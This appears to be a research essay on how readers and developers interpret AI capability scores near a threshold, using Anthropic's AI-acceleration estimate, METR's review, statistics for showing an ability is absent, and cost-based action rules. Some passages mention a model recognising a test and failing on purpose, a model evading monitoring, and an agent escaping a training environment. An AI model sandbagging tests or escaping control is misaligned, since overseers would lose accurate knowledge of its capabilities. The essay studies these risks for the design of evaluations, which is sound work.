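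METR suggested that Anthropic would have told readers more in August by calling the acceleration roughly two instead of less than two, because "less than 2" covers very different situations. The table gives the chance that the true acceleration was above two for several possible estimates. It assumes that each estimate has the same proportional uncertainty as METR's later estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

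| Estimate | Chance that the true figure is above 2 | Short description |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1% | less than 2 |
| 1.5 | 7% | less than 2 |
| 1.97 | 47% | less than 2 |
| 2.03 | 55% | more than 2 |

These percentages are rough, and they leave out the uncertainty about how to analyse the benchmarks. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce the 47% somewhat. Still, a reader who learned only that the figure was less than two couldn't have told whether the chance was remote or close to even. Moving the estimate from 1.97 to 2.03 would change the description to "more than two" while barely changing the chance.

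"About 2" has a different weakness, because it doesn't tell readers which side of the threshold Anthropic had decided it was on. Whether outside review is compulsory depends on this, so readers need to know it to check whether the company is keeping its promises. A company that wanted to avoid admitting a crossing could also describe an estimate of 2.3 as "about 2". Anthropic's August wording at least committed it to a position that METR could later dispute.

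In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate, said whether it thought that estimate was probably too high or too low, and acknowledged that the true figure might be above two. Two similar sentences in the public report would have given readers both the verdict and how narrow it was.

"Not yet" was a fair report of Anthropic's judgement, because its best guess was below two and it thought that guess was probably too high. But the public wording omitted the plausible alternative, which METR considered important enough to put in bold in the first lines of its summary. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

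Commercial secrecy explains some of the missing detail. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, reported sharing many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

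Anthropic plainly had reason to protect a recipe for training models faster, but it is less clear that it needed to keep secret how close the estimate was to the threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review, yet it let METR publish both the figure of 1.97 and the view that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Unless these were more sensitive in August than in November, Anthropic could have disclosed in August that the estimate was very close to two without revealing much sensitive information.

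METR had already questioned this part of Anthropic's risk reporting. In May, after reviewing the equivalent section of the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in line with an updated review. Anthropic's policy now asks outside reviewers to comment on the redactions as well as the reasoning, including whether the redacted material matters to any disagreement. These comments partly substitute for evidence readers can't see, but they don't help much if the review arrives late. By the time METR's two documents came out, the models covered in the August report were almost four months older.

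### What readers reacted to

Most of the detailed responses in November were about the size of METR's estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version, did address the threshold directly and judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) spends much more of its argument on what a doubling would imply about the help researchers were getting.

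Cotra starts from the fact that overall progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, it must do so by more than a factor of two to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra models this with a simple economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, and treats the two as similarly important. In this model, doubling the rate of discovery without more computing power takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

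The argument does not imply a sudden change at twofold acceleration. The table shows the calculation for several values of the acceleration. The calculation assumes that computing power and better methods contributed equally to earlier progress, as in the policy's example, and that better methods account for all of the speed-up.

| Overall acceleration | Acceleration in methods | Increase in research labour |
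|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.0 | 3.0 times | 9.0 times |
| 2.9 | 4.8 times | 23 times |

On this reasoning, the difference between 1.9 and 2.0 matters far less than the uncertainty about how to analyse the benchmarks. The values from 1.1 to 2.9 imply anything from a modest improvement in tools to the equivalent of 23 times as much labour. Cotra gave a range of about four to nine times, then raised the figure to around ten because easy discoveries run out faster when research speeds up.

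Cotra noted that this fitted reports from Anthropic's employees, who said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Those reports came from informal polls answered with emoji, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work also may not speed up progress by the same amount, because an engineer who can set up ten experiments in the time one used to take may still have to wait for computers to run them.

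Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was less surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared METR's result with earlier figures. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a system card about six weeks before, and about 1.7 in a later one. Including recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. A reader who sees these figures in sequence can treat the newest as another step in a trend, whether or not it is near a threshold. Mowshowitz quoted Cotra's conclusion about the threshold but described the changes to his own expectations as minor.

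Mowshowitz had also explained in August why such a crossing might not matter much. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Mowshowitz expected the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The developer would also, Mowshowitz expected, treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it was technically below the line. Mowshowitz still wanted developers to honour their thresholds, because that is the purpose of a commitment. But a reader who shares these expectations has little reason to revise their view of the danger when a company announces which side of a threshold it is on.

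The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reacted much more strongly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration due to AI, which is below two. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. The forecasters now all expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they named METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also moved strongly towards shorter timelines, because AI was causing a much larger speed-up than Davidson had expected.

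News coverage also emphasised the pace. The Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, opened with the finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. It reported METR's doubts about messy tasks and the disagreement within METR's team, but did not mention the threshold or give a range for the estimate. Brinsa came closest to treating the threshold as news, but Brinsa's complaint was that Anthropic had told the public less than it knew.

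These responses don't show that readers were free of a cliff effect. Two was both Anthropic's threshold and a memorable round number, so it is impossible to separate a reaction to the threshold from a reaction to the word "doubled". Nobody showed similar readers an estimate of 1.8 for comparison. The people who published detailed responses were also mostly specialists who had followed the subject for years. Several of them build numerical forecasts, where accelerations of 1.9 and 2.0 give almost the same answer.

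The contrast between August and November is more suggestive. The AI Futures Project dated its earlier forecast 16 August, two days after Anthropic publicly put its acceleration below two. METR later calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report already implied 1.97. If Anthropic had written "about 2" in August, the forecasters might have put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November much higher than 4%. But they might not have used the risk report at all, and an independent assessment and evidence from newer models also became available in November. In August the forecasters did not know the size of Anthropic's estimate, and no display of uncertainty could have revealed it while Anthropic kept the number private.

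## Where a capability threshold differs from p = 0.05

Nobody has measured a cliff effect at a capability threshold, so applying the findings on p-values to AI reports requires working out how the two settings differ. Some differences should weaken the effect, and others should strengthen it. Several probably don't change its size but make it more harmful, because readers who are falsely reassured by a score just below the threshold could leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

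### An unfamiliar line

Researchers see p = 0.05 throughout their training, and journals have long favoured results below it. Developers' cutoffs lack this history and vary from test to test, with a 50% pass rate on one and a ratio of 2 on another. Few readers could name any of them from memory. The cliff effect should therefore be weaker for these cutoffs. Fewer people showed the effect when Muradchanian and colleagues presented evidence as Bayes factors, which have less established cutoffs than p-values.

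When a report prints the cutoff next to the score, though, readers don't have to remember it. They are also comparing the score with a fixed value, which Helske and colleagues suspected makes cliffs more common. And when a news story gives only the verdict, its readers learn which side of the cutoff the model was on, but not how far from it. Nobody knows whether these influences outweigh the lack of a convention.

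Statistical tests usually concern an effect of exactly zero, which is plausible because a drug or course may do nothing. No one believes that a model's true pass rate is exactly at a cutoff such as 50%, or that danger begins there, so a jump in belief at a capability cutoff is even harder to justify than one at p = 0.05. But the company's obligations may change at the cutoff, and a reader who hears that a model now needs stronger safeguards could easily conclude that it has just become dangerous, which would strengthen the cliff effect.

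### Showing that an ability is absent

Researchers running a drug trial usually hope to find an effect, and a small or noisy trial makes that harder. But a small or noisy test helps a developer who hopes to find no dangerous ability, as developers usually do, if the developer treats a lack of clear evidence of danger as safety. Some of the journal editors whom McShane and Gal questioned made this kind of mistake when they took a non-significant result to mean that two drugs were equally good. The mistake does more harm when it leads a developer to leave out safeguards.

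The 2024 paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes test results as lower bounds on a model's capabilities. A model can do at least what it did in the test, and it might succeed under other conditions at tasks it failed.

Repeated failures can still limit how often a model succeeds under the conditions tested. Suppose it attempts a task n times, independently, and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

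(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) traces the exact formula to Clopper and Pearson (1934). Unlike the intervals in earlier examples, this bound puts the whole 5% allowance for error at one end.

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate also fails every trial |
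|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

Someone with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. The success rate a developer needs to rule out therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker could make. The trials must also be independent, so 50 attempts at one problem don't count as attempts at 50 problems.

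Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn this reasoning into a formal test. The developer names a success rate that would matter for safety and has to reject the possibility that the model's true rate is that high. They applied the test to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, because the evaluations had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

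Fifty failures in a row are too few to support a claim that the success rate is below 1%. The minimum is 299, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in about 26% of such tests, and a single success would defeat the claim. Running 630 trials and allowing up to two successes is no more likely to clear a model at 1%, and it clears a model at 0.1% about 97% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential version, in which testers check the evidence as it accumulates and stop once it is strong enough. When the model lacks the ability, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

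A safety test that finds no harmful answers can provide strong evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a test with 520 prompts. If the model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, finding no harmful answers favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

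A jump in belief can be justified when a model goes from no successes to one, unlike when a p-value crosses 0.05. In 299 trials, a single success raises the upper bound on the model's success rate only from 1.0% to about 1.6%. But if testers can reproduce that success, it shows that the model can do the task, which no number of failures can rule out.

### Errors outside the interval

Sampling error can push a score up or down, but weak elicitation pushes it down, and so does a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. A score just below a cutoff may therefore deserve more concern than its interval alone would justify. This makes the cliff effect more dangerous, though not steeper, because a reader may dismiss a score that understates what the model can do.

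Larger tests may not help. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task in 5% of attempts, and a 50% chance that it can't do the task at all. They also think there is a 10% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and fail every attempt on purpose. After 60 failures, the chance that the model is capable drops from 50% to about 12%. It is about 9% after both 300 and 3,000 failures, even though the 3/n bound has fallen to 0.1% by 3,000. Kaur similarly argues that if a model settles on one strategy after detecting a test, further trials can reveal no more than that strategy does.

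Better elicitation can make each trial more informative, which adding trials can't do. Kaur imagines a procedure that elicits harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it failed once on a model, that result would favour the model being acceptable by 9 to 1. If dangerous models gave harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a high success rate for an attack isn't enough. If the procedure worked on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure would favour the model being acceptable by only 1.5 to 1.

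Test tasks may also differ from the ones that matter. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of biological weapons. Researchers can't watch an amateur try to build one with AI, but they can test whether a model helps someone answer multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. A standard error on the test score doesn't account for the difference between those tasks.

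In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski found conditions under which a limited number of tests can support claims about performance across several environments. One condition is that the environments overlap enough. But they also proved that observing a system's inputs and outputs can't in general establish that a rule always holds. For instance, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test and still comply when a request includes an unusual phrase that nobody tried.

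*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large safety margin for any argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because people may build better tools around the model after its release. A cutoff with such a margin already allows for some underestimation of the model's ability, so readers need to know whether a cutoff includes one before they can interpret a score just above or below it.

### Several tests and the next model

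A p-value usually summarises one comparison, whereas a verdict on a model may combine a dozen tests. Mixed results could weaken the cliff effect, because no single cutoff stands out. But if the report's conclusion is that the model is "below the threshold", a reader who looks only at that sentence still sees a single cutoff.

Combining tests also changes the error rates. Suppose a developer clears a model of ten separate abilities and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the errors are independent and the model is right at the limit on all ten, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi suggest two corrections. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of abilities, so each test may wrongly clear a model only 0.5% of the time. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 trials without a success per ability,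 instead of 299.

If a score above the cutoff on any one of many tests counts as a warning, false alarms multiply and the developer gets used to explaining them away. Choosing in advance how to combine the tests makes warnings harder to explain away, but it doesn't remove errors that the tests share, such as weak elicitation, which could lower all the scores together.

A second trial of the same drug estimates the same effect as the first, but the next AI model will probably score higher than the last. A score just below a capability threshold is therefore also a warning that the next model may cross it. Readers who treat that score as a clean pass miss the warning, which makes the cliff effect more harmful here than at p = 0.05. On the other hand, readers who follow a series of models may focus more on the trend than on the threshold, as Mowshowitz did with successive estimates of Anthropic's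 acceleration.

### Who draws the line

Researchers gain from getting p-values below 0.05, but they didn't choose the number. A developer usually chooses its own threshold, runs the test and sells the model. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Distrust may weaken the cliff effect, as with pollution limits. The effect could do more harm among readers who trust the company, because they can't easily check whether a score just below the threshold should reassure them.

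The developer can also change the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit on risk makes such weakening visible. The scores cover only written policies, and what the companies do may be better or worse.

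Under California's law SB 53, companies choose their own risk management practices and disclose evidence, and government bodies can check their claims (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy. Such fines could make developers take their cutoffs more seriously, but they could also encourage vague policies, because it is easier to show that a company broke a numerical promise than a promise to act "as appropriate".

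### When to act on a score below the line

A developer that waits until its best estimate crosses the line is treating a false alarm and a miss as equally costly. They rarely are. Let P be the exceedance probability, F the cost of acting when the true value is below the line, and M the extra cost of failing to act when it is above. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of P × M. Acting is therefore better when

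P > F / (F + M)

For road salting, a false alarm (F) cost $1,000 and a miss (M) cost $5,000, which gives the 17% rule. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a dangerous capability reaches 10%.

The table applies this to the 45 software problems, again assuming that every pass rate seemed equally likely before testing.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the chance of being above the line exceeds | Fewest solved problems that justify action |
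|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 23 (51%) |
| 4 times | 20% | 20 (44%) |
| 9 times | 10% | 19 (42%) |
| 19 times | 5% | 17 (38%) |
| 99 times | 1% | 15 (33%) |

With 19 problems solved, the chance that the model is above 50% is only about 15%, but that is high enough to justify acting when a miss would do so much harm. A longer test would reduce the need for such caution. With 1,000 problems, a developer following the 10% rule would act at a score of about 48%, so a developer that wanted fewer false alarms would have a reason to lengthen its test.

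The costs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues base their cyber calculations on damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin for a numerical threshold. Still, the decision may depend less on the costs than one might expect. If a miss could cost anywhere from 3 to 30 times as much as a false alarm, the probability required for action ranges from 25% to 3%, but the number of solved problems required ranges only from 21 to 17.

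Developers may also weigh the two errors differently from everyone else, because they bear most of the harm from false alarms while other people suffer much of the harm from a miss. Suppose a false alarm does 10 units of harm and a miss does 90. A developer that counts all the harm should act once the probability that the capability is present reaches 10%. If it counts only a tenth of the harm from a miss, it will wait until the probability reaches 53%. Showing the developer a better estimate of the probability wouldn't change that threshold.

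The probability depends on judgement too. Someone who had previously seen a very similar model solve 10 out of 18 problems might combine those results with the 21 out of 45, which would raise the chance of being above the line from 33% to 45%. A developer could exploit this flexibility after seeing a score, so it should choose how to calculate the probability beforehand. The formula also treats all crossings as equally harmful. P should include the chance of errors such as weak elicitation, which the figures in the table leave out.

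### The argument over sharp lines

The cost rule changes the threshold but keeps a sharp cutoff, so a probability of 11% calls for action and one of 9% doesn't. Neyman and Pearson would have seen no contradiction in this, but their kind of rule keeps errors rare only if people follow it. If someone reconsiders the rule after every inconvenient result, its stated error rates no longer hold.

A little leniency near the threshold can greatly reduce how often a developer acts. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 55% and the developer must act if it solves at least 23 of 45 problems. The model will score too low to trigger action about a quarter of the time. If the developer also excuses scores of 23 and 24 as "too close to call", it will fail to act almost half the time. The developer may have a sensible explanation for each exception, but it would probably not look as hard for reasons to act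 on a score of 21.

Daniël Lakens, a psychologist who defends significance tests, supports sharp cutoffs but not 0.05 in particular. In 2018, Lakens and dozens of co-authors urged researchers to choose and justify a significance level for each study. Lakens and Maximilian Maier later described ways to do so, such as choosing the level that minimises the combined harm from false positives and false negatives. With Duygu Uygun Tunç and Mehmet Necip Tunç, Lakens has also argued that yes-or-no claims help science because other people can try to refute them. A researcher who reports only "some support" for a theory is harder to prove wrong. Similarly, outsiders can dispute a company's claim that its model is below a threshold, but have little to dispute in a statement that the evidence is mixed.

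This argument seems especially strong when the person interpreting a result benefits from a particular answer. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of science, warned in 2019 that abandoning statistical significance would give bias "a free pass". Karnofsky's account of the pressure on people judging Anthropic's results suggests the same concern applies to capability thresholds.

Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blakeley McShane made the opposing case in *Nature* in 2019, arguing with the support of more than 800 signatories that scientists should stop dividing results into significant and non-significant ones. One of their examples was a pair of studies of anti-inflammatory drugs that both estimated a 20% increase in the risk of an irregular heartbeat. The interval ran from a 3% decrease to a 48% increase in one study, and from a 9% to a 33% increase in the other. The researchers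 who ran the less precise study said that their results conflicted with the earlier ones because only the earlier ones were significant. In about half of a wider sample of 791 articles, researchers wrongly interpreted a non-significant result as showing no effect.

Amrhein, Greenland and McShane also rejected the argument that people need statistical significance to make decisions. They wrote that choices based on the costs, benefits and likelihoods of the possible consequences would always be better than choices based on significance alone, which is close to Lakens's advice to set error rates according to the costs of the errors. They did accept that a p-value could serve as a decision criterion in specialised uses such as manufacturing quality control.

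Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate what to believe from how to act. Neither side thinks the evidence changes abruptly between p = 0.049 and p = 0.051, and both accept that an organisation may need a fixed criterion for acting. They still disagree about whether scientists need yes-or-no claims and how far to trust people's judgement without them. For capability tests, a compromise would be to report how strong the evidence is, and to act when the probability reaches a level chosen in advance.

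Capability testing resembles quality control in that a developer checks one product after another and decides whether to release each. But a factory can learn its error rates by inspecting what it shipped. Nobody knows how often current capability tests clear a dangerous model. This weakens the argument that a sharp rule will keep errors rare, so the case for such rules rests more on accountability. A company that breaks a clear rule leaves evidence that it did so, even if the threshold was set in the wrong place.

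### Changing the rule instead of the display

A gradient plot or an exceedance probability might change what readers believe about a near miss, but it doesn't change what the company has to do. A different rule can prompt action on a near miss even if every reader misreads the score.

Google DeepMind's early-warning tests each have an alert threshold, a score suggesting that a model might reach a capability threshold before the next round of tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so a model could cross a threshold between tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a cyber ability but not the capability threshold. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

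The right distance between an alert and a capability threshold depends partly on preparation time. Suppose scores rise by two points a month, the developer tests every three months, and a safeguard takes four months to build. In the worst case, seven months could pass between a model reaching the alert score and the safeguard being ready. If the main cutoff is 50%, the alert should be at 36%. A more precise test would not shorten this delay, so uncertainty in the score is not the only reason to act early.

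OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold without firm evidence that it had. In July 2025, it classified ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and applied the matching safeguards. It said it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic similarly applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

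Precautionary classification reduces the danger of false reassurance, but it can lead readers to overestimate the model. Someone who sees only the label "High" may think OpenAI found the capability, when it had only failed to rule it out. A report can prevent this by giving the classification and the evidence separately.

Staged responses divide one large change in action into several smaller ones, and the cost rule helps set where each begins. Suppose repeating a test would do 1 unit of harm if the repeat were unnecessary, but would prevent 99 units if the model were over the line. The developer should then repeat the test when the exceedance probability passes 1%. If the same two figures were 10 and 90 for restricting access, restrictions should start at 10%. If they were 100 and 100 for a delay, the delay should start at 50%. These responses would begin when the model solved 15, 19 and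 23 of the 45 software problems.

Each stage adds a threshold, so staging may create more cliffs in readers' confidence. But a mistake at any one threshold has smaller consequences, and the people judging the score have less reason to argue that the model is below that threshold. However, a developer might respond to every warning with another test and never reach the expensive stages. Setting the later stages in advance would make this harder.

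OpenAI's most recent proposal would apply successive limits across the industry. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there were reasons both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. It said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment.

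The company suggests measuring perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed it as a shared measure a week earlier. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next pieces of text. The loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower number means better predictions on either scale.

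Developers can measure perplexity on enormous amounts of text, which makes sampling error tiny. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. He noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

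*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower on the index (137 versus 149). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A very narrow interval around each model's loss would not have revealed this problem.

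Kaplan also warned that developers could make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought carried a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Kaplan wanted developers to track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, alongside loss. Tracking these would catch more kinds of progress, but it would bring back the difficulty of combining several uncertain measures into one verdict.

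OpenAI's proposal also left open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026) concluded in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounted to having no limits. That may be too harsh for an opening proposal, but if limits can be loosened, companies will be able to reinterpret them to suit themselves unless the conditions for loosening are as clear as the limits.

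Outsiders can't judge whether a developer followed any of these rules unless its reports give enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts, covers much of what they would need. Its checklist includes a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, the number of test items, the results that would rule an ability in or out, and scores under other testing conditions. Developers should also say what evidence would overturn their conclusions, whether they registered it beforehand, how they expect scores to change in the near future, and where people disagreed about the interpretation.

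STREAM recommends that developers share sensitive details with an independent third party and publish a statement from it. Anthropic could have used such a statement for its acceleration estimate in August 2026. However, STREAM was written for chemical and biological benchmarks, and it assesses how well developers report a test, not how good the test is. Its checklist also doesn't include the probability that a model is above the cutoff. A developer could meet the uncertainty requirement with an ordinary confidence interval, the format that produced the largest cliff in Helske and colleagues' first experiment.
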